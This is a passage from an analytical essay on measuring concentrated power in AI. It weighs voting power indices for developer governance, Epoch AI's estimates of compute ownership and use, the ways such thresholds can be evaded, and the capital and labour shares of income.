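Founders and foundations control several other AI developers. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025, so his index was 1 on ordinary shareholder votes, including the election of the entire board. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had slightly more than half of the votes at the end of 2024, but neither had a majority alone. Their index is 1 if they count as one voter, but each has a lower index if they count separately. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave its nonprofit foundation the right to appoint all of the company's directors, so the foundation has an index of 1 on those appointments and the investors have 0.

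An index of 1 is therefore a poor tripwire. Most of the leading American developers would trigger it, the first of them years ago, and so would many companies that have nothing to do with AI. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. These share structures are usually meant to give somebody a majority of the votes, though not all of them do.

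At companies like these, a lawyer could also find the answer in the charter without calculating anything. The indices add more where nobody has a majority, such as on a board, on a government council, or in a company with scattered owners. Whether they can be trusted in those cases has to be tested empirically.

### Tests against real companies and elections

Power indices can rarely be checked against independent evidence of power. Companies are a partial exception, because investors and researchers have long had views about who controls them. *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) tests both indices against these views, using 1985 and 1986 records of every shareholding above 0.25% in 444 large British companies.

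Leech drew his standard from several sources. In the 1930s, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means studied American companies and concluded that a shareholder with about 20% could usually dominate if the remaining shares were scattered. The London Stock Exchange's rules defined a controlling shareholding as 30%. Leech therefore expected a good index to be close to 1 for almost every largest shareholder with more than 30%, for many with 20% to 30%, and for virtually none with less than 15%. He also expected it to be lower when there was a second large shareholder. Since he had no data on the smallest holdings, he calculated each index twice, once assuming that they were as concentrated as possible and once that they were infinitely dispersed.

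| Company | Largest holding | Second largest | Banzhaf index of the largest | Shapley-Shubik index of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 0.98–1.00 | 0.28 |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 0.20–0.23 | 0.25 |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 0.93–0.97 | 0.45 |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 0.37–0.55 | 0.36 |
| Ropner | 41.0% | 6.0% | 1.00 | 0.68 |

As Leech expected, the Banzhaf index showed that the largest shareholder had almost complete control at Sun Life but only about a fifth as much at Liberty, where a rival held nearly the same stake. The Shapley-Shubik index hardly differed between the two companies, and Leech concluded that it was unsuitable for this purpose.

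The two indices give different results for Sun Life because they make different assumptions about whether small shareholders vote together. The largest shareholder decides a vote whenever the others, who hold 77.8%, cast between 27.8% and 50% of the total votes in favour. If thousands of small shareholders each decide independently by coin toss, their votes split almost evenly, with about 39% of the total in favour, so the largest shareholder decides practically every time. If they instead all respond to a proposal's general appeal, p, the largest shareholder decides only when p is between 0.36 and 0.64, about 28% of its range.

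Voters in elections do move together. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-tossing assumption on American and European elections. If voters tossed coins, large electorates would produce much closer results than small ones, because chance differences average out. The typical margin, as a share of the vote, would be proportional to the number of voters raised to the power of −0.5. In the states' votes for president from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16. Margins in legislative and European national elections were similarly insensitive to the number of voters.

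Gelman and colleagues then removed the national swing from the presidential results and shuffled congressional districts at random between states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what coin-tossing predicts. National and regional swings in opinion therefore explain the standard model's failure. The practical error is large, because the model implies that a voter's chance of deciding an election is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, when it is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters.

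This study tested the Banzhaf index and its relatives, so it doesn't bear directly on the Shapley-Shubik index. It also concerned mass electorates, while the bodies that matter most for AI might have seven or nine members. But the coin-tossing assumption that failed for elections also makes the Banzhaf index look so good for companies, and shareholders have shared influences too, such as the advisory firms that recommend how funds should vote. Leech also tested the indices against expert opinion about control and had no record of who won contested votes. The true power of a 22% shareholder probably lies somewhere in the very wide interval between the two indices.

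Missing data can widen it further. The largest shareholder in Berisford, another of Leech's companies, held 5.8%. Its Banzhaf index was 0.08 if the unseen shareholdings were concentrated and 0.53 if they were dispersed. A regulator would need data on thousands of tiny holdings to tell whether the index had crossed a threshold of 0.5.

The indices do better under controlled conditions. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which people were given blocks of votes and bargained in supervised online chat rooms designed to keep out other political forces. Two standard indices reflected the power that the blocks conferred, while other indices and vote shares did not. This is good evidence that the mathematics captures something real, but the forces that the experimenters removed may matter most outside the laboratory.

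One remedy is to replace the coin flips with voting data. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a voter's power as the probability that a motion passes if the voter supports it, minus the probability that it passes if the voter opposes it. Estimating these probabilities requires many voting records, but few corporate boards publish their votes, and most hold too few contested votes for reliable estimates. The estimates can also fail to distinguish followers from leaders. If one director always copies another who always wins, both get a perfect score.

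### What kind of power is a swing?

Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who wrote a standard book on the subject, distinguish between two notions of voting power. I-power, which the Banzhaf index measures, is influence over a decision whose consequences are the same whoever supported it. P-power, which the Shapley-Shubik index measures, is a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves. Felsenthal and Machover were sceptical about the idea of power as a prize.

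The sociologist James Coleman criticized the Shapley-Shubik index in 1971, as Leech recounts. He argued that most votes decide whether to take some action, and that the winners can't divide its consequences as they please. This seems right for the decisions that matter here. When a board votes on releasing a dangerous model, the winning side doesn't receive a fixed quantity of anything. Coleman also objected that the index gives each very small or very large coalition far more weight than each mid-sized one. With seven voters, joining the other six counts twenty times as much as joining a particular three. One reply is that there are twenty possible groups of three, so each size of coalition has the same total weight.

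Brian Barry raised a different difficulty in *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980). People can get what they want because they made a difference, which he called decisiveness, or because it would have happened anyway, which he called luck. If everyone votes by coin toss, a voter with an index of 0 still ends up on the winning side half the time. An Anthropic shareholder who agrees with the founders on every vote is always on the winning side. Barry thought the indices were a poor guide to power because they ignore what voters want.

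Defenders of the indices reply that ignoring voters' preferences is deliberate. Leech says that an index can't predict any particular vote but can help people understand or design a voting system. Rules also tend to outlast the opinions of the people who vote under them. This is a good reply for anyone worried about entrenchment, since a founder with complete control and agreeable opinions keeps that control if his opinions change. An index is less helpful for deciding when to intervene, because it ignores intentions and so can be the same the day before a power grab as it was ten years earlier.

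Voting power indices also have a problem if power is defined as the ability to secure an outcome against resistance. In the opening example, the shareholder with one vote has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/6, but she can't secure anything that the shareholder with 50 votes opposes. Only a voter with an index of 1 has that ability. A lower index is the chance that the other voters will split in a way that makes her vote decisive.

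Asking who can block a decision may be more useful for oversight. Coleman also proposed a measure of this, the power to prevent action, which is a voter's swings divided by the number of winning coalitions. In the opening example, all three winning coalitions include A, so A's power to prevent action is 3/3, while B's and C's is 1/3 each. This at least measures the formal part of contestability. On ordinary resolutions at Anthropic, the Class A shareholders' power to prevent action is 0 as long as the founders agree.

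### Keeping control out of the count

The formulas treat every registered voter as separate, so a private agreement to vote together can hide control completely. At Liberty, the two largest shareholders had Banzhaf indices of about 0.2 each and together held 45% of the votes. Leech found that a single shareholder with 43% of another company, Steel Brothers, had an index of 0.99, even though a rival held 21%. An agreement between Liberty's two largest shareholders would probably have given them similar control, and the share register would not have changed. Analysts can recalculate the index with the two as one voter, but only if they know about the agreement.

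An investor can also hide control by splitting a holding. Suppose one investor has 51 votes and another has 49, with a quota of 51. The first has an index of 1. If she moves her shares to three nominee companies with 17 votes each, and officials don't know she controls them, both normalised indices give each nominee 1/6 and the other investor 1/2. The other investor then looks like the most powerful shareholder, even though he can't win a single vote. Chains of companies that own each other make control harder to trace. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, note that the classical indices handle such cross-shareholdings poorly because they were designed for a single, isolated vote.

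Changing the quota can be even more effective. If founders hold 50.1% of the votes and thousands of small shareholders hold the rest, raising the quota from a simple majority to 80% means that a motion needs the founders and about 60% of the small shareholders' votes. If each small shareholder votes by an independent coin toss, they almost never reach 60%, so almost nothing passes whatever the founders do, and the founders' Banzhaf index drops from 1 to nearly 0. Their Shapley-Shubik index drops to 0.4. Yet the founders can still block everything, and if their allies already run the company, blocking may be all they need. Coleman's power to prevent action is 1 at both quotas, which is a strong reason to report it alongside the other indices.

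A shareholder can also stop just short of a majority. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's arrangement follows one at Palantir, whose founders have special shares that can bring them to just under half of the votes. They give up very little power by stopping there. In Leech's sample, a 49.95% stake in Associated Newspapers had a power index of at least 0.98 on both measures.

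The last route is to move the decision out of the voting body. Leech notes that many fund managers avoided voting at shareholder meetings and put pressure on company managers in private. Hadshar's fictional Apex AI goes further. It has three representatives on the nine-seat council, and its models advise the other six members. If Apex's representatives vote together, the other members vote separately, and five votes are enough, Apex has a Shapley-Shubik index of 3/7 and a Banzhaf index of 0.78. Both are more alarming than a third of the seats, so the indices do add something, but neither measures any influence Apex gains through its models' advice.

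Power in real organisations can also diverge from the voting rules, sometimes within days. In November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, a sufficient majority. Most of the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and in less than a week Altman was back in the job and most of the directors who had opposed him were gone. The rules allowed the board to contest its chief executive's power, but the employees and Microsoft settled the matter without having a vote.

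### Known rules and a voting tripwire

A power index can be calculated only if the voting rule is known. The overview *Voting Power* starts its formal description of any institution with a comprehensive list of decision makers, and an index also requires the number of votes each one has and the quota needed to pass a decision. Listed companies have to publish much of this information, but other bodies may not have to. According to loops, the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust was not public as of October 2026, so outsiders could work out the trust's power to elect directors but not the power of any individual trustee. A ruling party, a security service or an informal circle of advisers may have no fixed voting rule.

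No prominent AI governance proposal appears to use either index as a trigger. Abeltino and colleagues describe applications to corporate control, global supply chains and political networks, where researchers use the indices to analyse power, not to trigger a response.

A holder's share of the votes, by contrast, already serves as a tripwire in company law. Under Britain's Takeover Code, anyone who acquires 30% of the votes in a listed company normally has to offer to buy everyone else's shares. The Code counts people who act in concert as one holder, so the rule covers private agreements if the authorities can prove them. Investors in British takeovers commonly stop just below the threshold, at 29.9%.

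An equivalent for AI would work better if it reacted to changes in the rules rather than the level of an index. Somebody already controls most large developers, so the level would reveal little. But a new class of shares, a higher quota, or an amendment ending a trust's right to appoint directors could leave no outsider able to block a decision. Such changes usually leave a legal record, and a regulator could require developers to report them before they take effect.

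## What do shares of computing power show?

Computing power, usually called compute, is more physical than voting rules, which exist on paper, or market shares, which depend on how someone defines the market. Developers train and run frontier models on specialised chips, and the largest developers use the equivalent of a million or more chips. An actor's compute share is the fraction of the world's AI computing capacity that it owns or uses.

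Compute has become the favoured physical indicator in AI governance partly because large amounts of it are hard to hide. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Chips are also standard products with published specifications, and the sales of a few companies cover almost the whole supply. Shares of compute add up to 100% because a chip that is busy with one developer's work can't do another's, whereas any number of developers can use copies of the same algorithm at once.

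Nobody publishes a full count, though. The most detailed estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

### How to count the world's AI chips

Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. It takes the maximum number of 8-bit operations (a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic) that a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's 1,979 trillion, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The seventh generation of Google's AI chip, the TPU, can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

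To find out who owns the chips, Epoch AI first estimates how many each manufacturer has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices. It then divides them among the buyers. For Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, this takes four steps:

1. Nvidia's own statements provide a total. The company has repeatedly said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue.
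2. Financial analysts' estimates divide that total among companies. They put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's revenue, for example, or roughly 21% of its data-centre revenue.
3. Capital spending provides a check. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing investment. That seemed unlikely in the middle of an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.
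4. The largest buyers pay 5% to 10% less than others, so Epoch AI assumes that they get 3% to 6% more chips for each dollar than the average buyer.

Epoch AI simply assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to the company that designed them. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, it runs the calculation thousands of times with different values and reports the median and a range.

The method did well in one test. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, publishes its power capacity every quarter. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate how many chips CoreWeave had and how much it should have earned from them in 2025. The revenue estimate was $4.93 billion, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. But the companies with the most chips disclose much less than CoreWeave does.

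### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about 25% and all Chinese companies together just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta owned roughly 10%, which leaves about 61% for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle combined. This is hard to reconcile with Stead and Hobbs's statement that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds.

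Epoch AI's figures have also changed between versions. An earlier version put the same five companies' share of computing power at about two-thirds, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. The later figures are a few points higher for both dates, probably because the data were revised. A tripwire set at 70% would have been triggered by the later figures but not the earlier ones.

The companies that own the most chips do not necessarily use the most computing power for frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The ownership figures include some chips that were not yet running. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is Elon Musk's AI developer.

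| Developer | Used (90% range) | Owned by the developer or its parent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | almost none |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | about 5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | almost none |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | about 2.3 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | about 0.55 |

The evidence behind these rows varies a lot. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts that the company disclosed into chips, using the power needs of each Nvidia model and the mix that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gives 1.64 million, which is close to the first estimate.

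The main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo to investors in which OpenAI put it at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Both figures could be right if Anthropic expanded late in the year or paid less for its chips. Still, a regulator would not want to rely on a company's estimate of its rival's capacity.

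### The same chips can be 8.5% or 14%

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put OpenAI's share of the world's running compute at around 10% to 15%, and the combined share of the five developers at probably under half. The exact shares depend on the world total. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if the delay is three months, but only about 12 million if it is six.

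| World total | OpenAI (1.7 million) | All five developers (6.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million, all chips sold | 8.5% | 31% |
| 16 million, three-month delay | 10.6% | 38% |
| 12 million, six-month delay | 14% | 51% |

OpenAI would therefore cross a 10% threshold with two of these totals but not with the third. Including the ends of OpenAI's own range would widen the estimate of its share to between 6% and 18%. The top of that interval is unlikely because a long delay means fewer chips running worldwide, but also fewer of the newest and fastest ones at OpenAI.

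People also disagree about which chips count as OpenAI's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that might equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves these out because OpenAI didn't pay for them and probably couldn't have switched them to research. It includes similar chips in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them. Both choices are sensible, but adding a quarter to OpenAI's compute would raise its share from 8.5% to 10.6%, even using the largest estimate of the world total.

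### How quickly a share can grow

An actor's share grows whenever its compute grows faster than the world's. If its compute multiplies by g each year and the world's by G, a starting share s₀ becomes

s(t) = s₀ × (g/G)ᵗ

after t years. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI uses these rates in what it calls a naive illustration, starting from a combined share of 20% for OpenAI and Anthropic. With g = 4 and G = 3, the share grows by a third each year. It doubles to 40% in ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years and reaches 80% in just under five.

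The same formula can convert measurement errors into delays. If the world total is 20 million instead of 12 million, OpenAI's share is three-fifths as large, and at these growth rates it would take about 1.8 years to catch up. Two regulators with the same threshold and the same information about OpenAI could therefore raise the alarm almost two years apart if they used different world totals. Publication adds to the delay. Epoch AI released its estimates for December 2025 in September 2026, and a share of 20% would have grown to about 25% in those nine months.

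Recent data suggest that the world's compute may be growing more slowly than in the illustration. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total compute came to grow at that rate while a developer's compute kept quadrupling each year, the developer's share would double in a year and a half.

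No developer's share can keep rising rapidly for long, because it can't exceed 100%. Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, they can expand only as fast as the chip industry does. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. It estimated that sustaining fourfold growth after that would require this spending to more than double every year. A developer's share could still reach a level that already worries people before the rapid rise ends.

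### Owning, renting and directing compute

Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but much of it is unavailable to Google DeepMind. Epoch AI works out the laboratory's portion as follows. Of the five million H100-equivalents that Google owned at the end of 2025, about 3.4 million were running. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of its computing for machine learning serves Google Cloud, the business that rents out chips and sells AI services to other companies. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half, through paying business customers, and 57% of the other half, which also runs search, advertising and maps. DeepMind's portion is then

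0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

of the running chips, or about 1.6 million. Only the even split comes from Google. The other two percentages involve what Epoch AI calls "significant guesswork", and DeepMind's portion could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 67%. So Google owns almost three times as much compute as OpenAI uses, yet nobody outside the two companies can say which laboratory has more.

Contracts determine who can direct the chips, meaning who decides what they will do next, so knowing who owns or uses them isn't enough. Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its TPUs. According to a Taiwanese news report (台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026)), the research firm SemiAnalysis argued in July 2026 that Google had harmed its own laboratory by not including a clause that would let it take the chips back. If SemiAnalysis is right, Google still counts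 as the owner of computing power that it can't direct. With such a clause, Google could have cut off a competitor's supply at a critical moment, which would have given it much more power with the same number of chips.

Musk's company made a similar deal, agreeing to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second data centre, for a total of up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. The deal did not change ownership shares, but Colossus 1 alone provides a quarter as much compute as Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025.

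Governments can also direct compute, since they can seize or regulate data centres on their territory. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These figures are based on location, so they include chips that foreign companies own.

Of these, the ability to direct compute is the closest to power for the purposes of a tripwire. A good register would record who owns each large cluster of chips, who uses it, and who could reassign it at short notice. Finding out who could reassign a cluster would require access to contracts, which is much harder for outsiders to get than an estimate of electricity use.

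### Does more compute mean a lasting lead?

A large compute share is dangerous mainly if it gives an actor capabilities that others can't match. Compute share and capability are only loosely linked, at least among the leading developers. In early November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Yet Anthropic had used only about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic was adding compute very quickly in 2026.

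*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares a frontier developer, whose investment in compute grows exponentially, with a developer on a small fixed budget. Better hardware and algorithms benefit both, so the second developer's effective compute also grows exponentially, but more slowly. The paper finds that whether the performance gap eventually closes depends on how we measure performance.

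Suppose a task consists of independent steps and a model has to get every step right. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic follows the paper's reasoning. The smaller developer cuts its errors to a tenth of what they were, while the frontier developer cuts its own to a hundredth.

| Model | Errors per step | Success on a 10-step task | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
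| Small developer, now | 1% | 90% | about 70 steps |
| Frontier developer, now | 0.1% | 99% | about 700 steps |
| Small developer, later | 0.1% | 99% | about 700 steps |
| Frontier developer, later | 0.001% | 99.99% | about 70,000 steps |

Both columns describe the same two models. The gap between them on the ten-step task shrinks from nine percentage points to one, but the gap in the length of task each can complete grows from a factor of ten to a factor of a hundred.

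Fogelson and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, as a test score does, the performance gap always closes eventually. If it has no upper limit, then under mild conditions the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), which is itself extremely slow, where C is effective compute. When two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, the difference between the logarithms of their compute grows steadily. If we take the logarithm again, the difference settles at a constant, so the smaller developer catches up on any measure that grows more slowly than this.

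In chess, for example, extra computing power no longer helps anyone who only wants to beat humans, because any cheap smartphone can now defeat the world champion. It may still help someone who wants to beat another chess engine.

Power depends more on whether an actor can prevail against others who also have AI than on whether it reaches a fixed level of ability. Fogelson and colleagues leave winner-takes-all contests out of their formal framework because the outcome depends on several actors' capabilities at once. But they note that the prize might always go to the frontier developer, even when its advantage has become tiny. They expect that "owners of compute capital can entrench their advantage" where unlimited improvement is valuable. If a fixed level of ability is enough, as it may be for guiding a novice through part of a weapons project, they expect that ability to spread, so a high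 compute share would give only temporary control over it.

The theory concerns the long run and gives no dates. Even a gap that eventually closes usually widens first, and closing it may take many years. It could take even longer if the leading developers keep their best algorithms secret, because the model assumes that everyone benefits from the same progress. The gap in compute itself may stop growing, though, if revenue no longer pays for ever larger investments. The widening phase matters most for a tripwire, because an actor could capture a government even if its lead lasted only five years.

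### Ways around a compute limit

The simplest way to avoid a limit on owning computing power is to rent it. OpenAI, probably the largest user among the five developers, would have an ownership share of almost zero. A limit on use would cover OpenAI but not a cloud company that could cut off its customers, so a regulator would need to apply both limits.

Companies can also spread chips among affiliates. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's other large data centre, and Meta plans a similar structure for one called Hyperion. Such deals usually have ordinary financial motives. Epoch AI assigns the chips to the technology company without applying strict legal criteria, which is fine for research. A legal threshold would need a precise definition of ownership, and a company could then avoid the threshold by dividing its chips among several ventures that each fall below it. The rule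 on acting in concert in Britain's Takeover Code would be a natural model for preventing this.

Export controls provide the best-known example of a company designing products to stay below a numerical threshold. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that combined high processing performance with the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at exactly 600, so Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, which processed just as fast but exchanged data at 400. It then released the H800, a similar version of the H100. A year after imposing the controls, the United States dropped the data-exchange condition, which brought both chips under the restrictions. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H100's processing speed but had faster memory, and memory speed often determines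 how quickly a chip can run a finished model. The United States restricted the H20 in 2025.

All these chips complied with the rules when Nvidia designed them, but they still gave Chinese developers more capability than the rules were meant to allow. They also show a weakness of the H100-equivalent, which measures only processing speed. An H800 therefore counts as a full H100, while about seven H20s count as one. Epoch AI warns that its conversions are approximate and work best for training.

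The official count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that buyers smuggled between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. Including the smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share of ownership from just over 5% to between 6.5% and 13%. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, which was legal as of early 2026, and the ownership figures don't reflect this.

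Finally, the count becomes outdated as each unit of compute does more work. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. A threshold set at a fixed number of chips would soon permit far more capability than intended.

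A threshold based on shares is more reliable, because improvements that reach everybody leave the shares unchanged. It fails when one actor improves faster than the rest. If a developer has 10% of the world's compute and secretly learns to get three times as much from each chip as anyone else, it effectively has 25%, but its data centres would look the same from outside.

### Is compute popular only because we can count it?

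One objection is that compute may have become the favoured indicator because it is countable, even though the most dangerous kinds of power are not. A regulator that watches chips could overlook a company with modest compute and great influence over officials, and that company would have good reason to support a compute threshold. The objection is stronger because even compute is difficult to count, as the wide range of estimates for OpenAI shows.

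Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a tripwire has to use something outsiders can check. Koessler and colleagues make a modest version of this case, recommending computing power as a first filter. Chips also give early notice, because an actor has to buy and install them before using them. Chip counts are poor mainly because companies keep them secret. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, but the developers surely know. A law could require each large operator to report its running chips and major tenants every quarter. That would remove most of the uncertainty about OpenAI's share, but not about smuggled chips or secret algorithms.

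This reply justifies using compute shares to decide whom to investigate, but not to impose automatic penalties, because a large share can belong to a cloud company that rents its chips to thousands of customers. An investigator who finds a high share would need to read the contracts to see whether one actor could use all of that capacity for its own purposes.

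## What do shares of capital and ownership show?

Companies often raise the money for chips well before the chips are running. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its stock market debut and a private share sale in November 2026 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Figures on capital might therefore give an earlier warning than figures on compute. But people use at least four capital figures, and they measure different things.

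Shares of AI investment show where new money is going. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* counted $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI companies in 2025, 23 times as much as in Chinese ones. These figures leave out the Chinese government's investment funds and whatever Google or Microsoft spend on data centres out of their own profits.

Shares of stock market value reflect what investors expect companies to earn. Bianco (2026) calculated in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* that 41 AI-related companies, including eight utilities, made up 48.68% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in October 2026. Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, put AI-related companies at well over $25 trillion in a stock market worth about $80 trillion, or roughly a third. Nvidia alone was worth more than $5 trillion, or over 6% of that market.

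Ownership stakes show who has a claim on a developer's profits. In a preliminary filing, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

Capital's share of national income is roughly what remains after workers have been paid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of US business output at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The other 46.2% is mainly profit, interest, rent and depreciation. Capital's share doesn't show who is powerful, but some researchers think it matters a great deal for everyone else.

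### Does a falling labour share weaken most people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Workers who are hard to replace can also strike. If AI does most of the work, most income will go to whoever owns the AI. Governments could then fund themselves by taxing a few companies, and neither they nor the companies would lose much by ignoring the public.

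Oil states are the nearest precedent, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing many workers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. But a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over time, found that rising oil income did not generally make them less democratic, so the precedent is disputed.

Economists have several objections to using the labour share as a sign of bargaining power. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated in 2013 that about a third of the published decline in the American labour share was an artefact of how statisticians divide self-employed people's income between labour and capital. Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that housing accounted for much of the long-run rise in capital's share, and owning houses has little to do with controlling AI. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence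 Summers argued in 2020 that workers lost bargaining power as unions declined, and that their share of income fell as a result. If they are right, a falling labour share would give warning only after workers had already lost power.

It isn't even clear which way AI will push the share. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, models an economy in which machines do some tasks, people do the rest, and neither kind of task easily substitutes for the other. Better machines can make the remaining human work scarcer and more valuable in such an economy, so the outcome depends on how AI enters the equations. Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and AI doubles in capability, while the amounts of capital and labour stay the same. Then

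capital's new share = 0.4m / (0.4m + 0.6)

where m depends on the model. If better AI works like having twice as much capital, Nayebi's figure for how easily tasks substitute gives m = 0.70, and capital's share falls to 32%. Nayebi rejects this version because it makes AI look least important where tasks are hardest to substitute. In the version Nayebi prefers, m = 2.86 and capital's share rises to 66%. One modelling choice therefore decides whether the indicator rises or falls.

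The labour share also measures what workers are paid, which can be very different from how much production they could stop by refusing to work. In Nayebi's model, production falls to zero if everyone doing the remaining human tasks stops work, even if their wages make up only 5% of income. Conversely, payments to the public could replace lost wages but leave recipients with no work to withhold. Nayebi calculates that funding such payments at 11% of GDP would require AI to make automated tasks about five to seven times as productive as today, or about 3.2 times if the public captured a third of AI's capital income instead of roughly 15%.

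The labour share is also hard to use as a tripwire because it is measured for a whole country. If it fell below 50%, a regulator would have no particular person or company to act against.

### How 26% of the profits can bring full control

Ownership stakes do point to particular actors, but an investor with a small claim on a company's profits can have complete control of it, even when all shares have equal votes. Suppose company B is worth $100 billion. Company A owns 51% of B and nothing else, so A is worth about $51 billion, and an investor buys 51% of A for $26 billion. She chooses A's directors, who vote A's majority stake in B, so she controls both companies. Her claim on B's profits is only 0.51 × 0.51 = 26%. Adding another company to the chain would cut her claim to 13%, and adding a second would cut it to 7%, but she would keep control. B's list of shareholders would include A but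 not her.

In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) traced chains of ownership around the world. They started with 43,060 multinational companies in a 2007 database, then added the companies' owners, the owners' owners, and the subsidiaries below them. The resulting network had 600,508 companies and shareholders, joined by about a million ownership links.

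They then converted ownership into control. Their simplest rule gives a majority shareholder full control and everyone else none, and they checked the results with two other rules. An actor's total control, cᵢ, is

cᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ Cᵢⱼcⱼ

Here Cᵢⱼ is actor i's control over company j, and vⱼ is the company's revenue. The first sum covers the companies that i controls directly, and the second adds whatever those companies control in turn. In the example above, the formula attributes all of B's revenue to the investor. The formula overestimates control when companies own shares in each other, because it counts the same revenue repeatedly. Vitali and her colleagues developed a correction for this.

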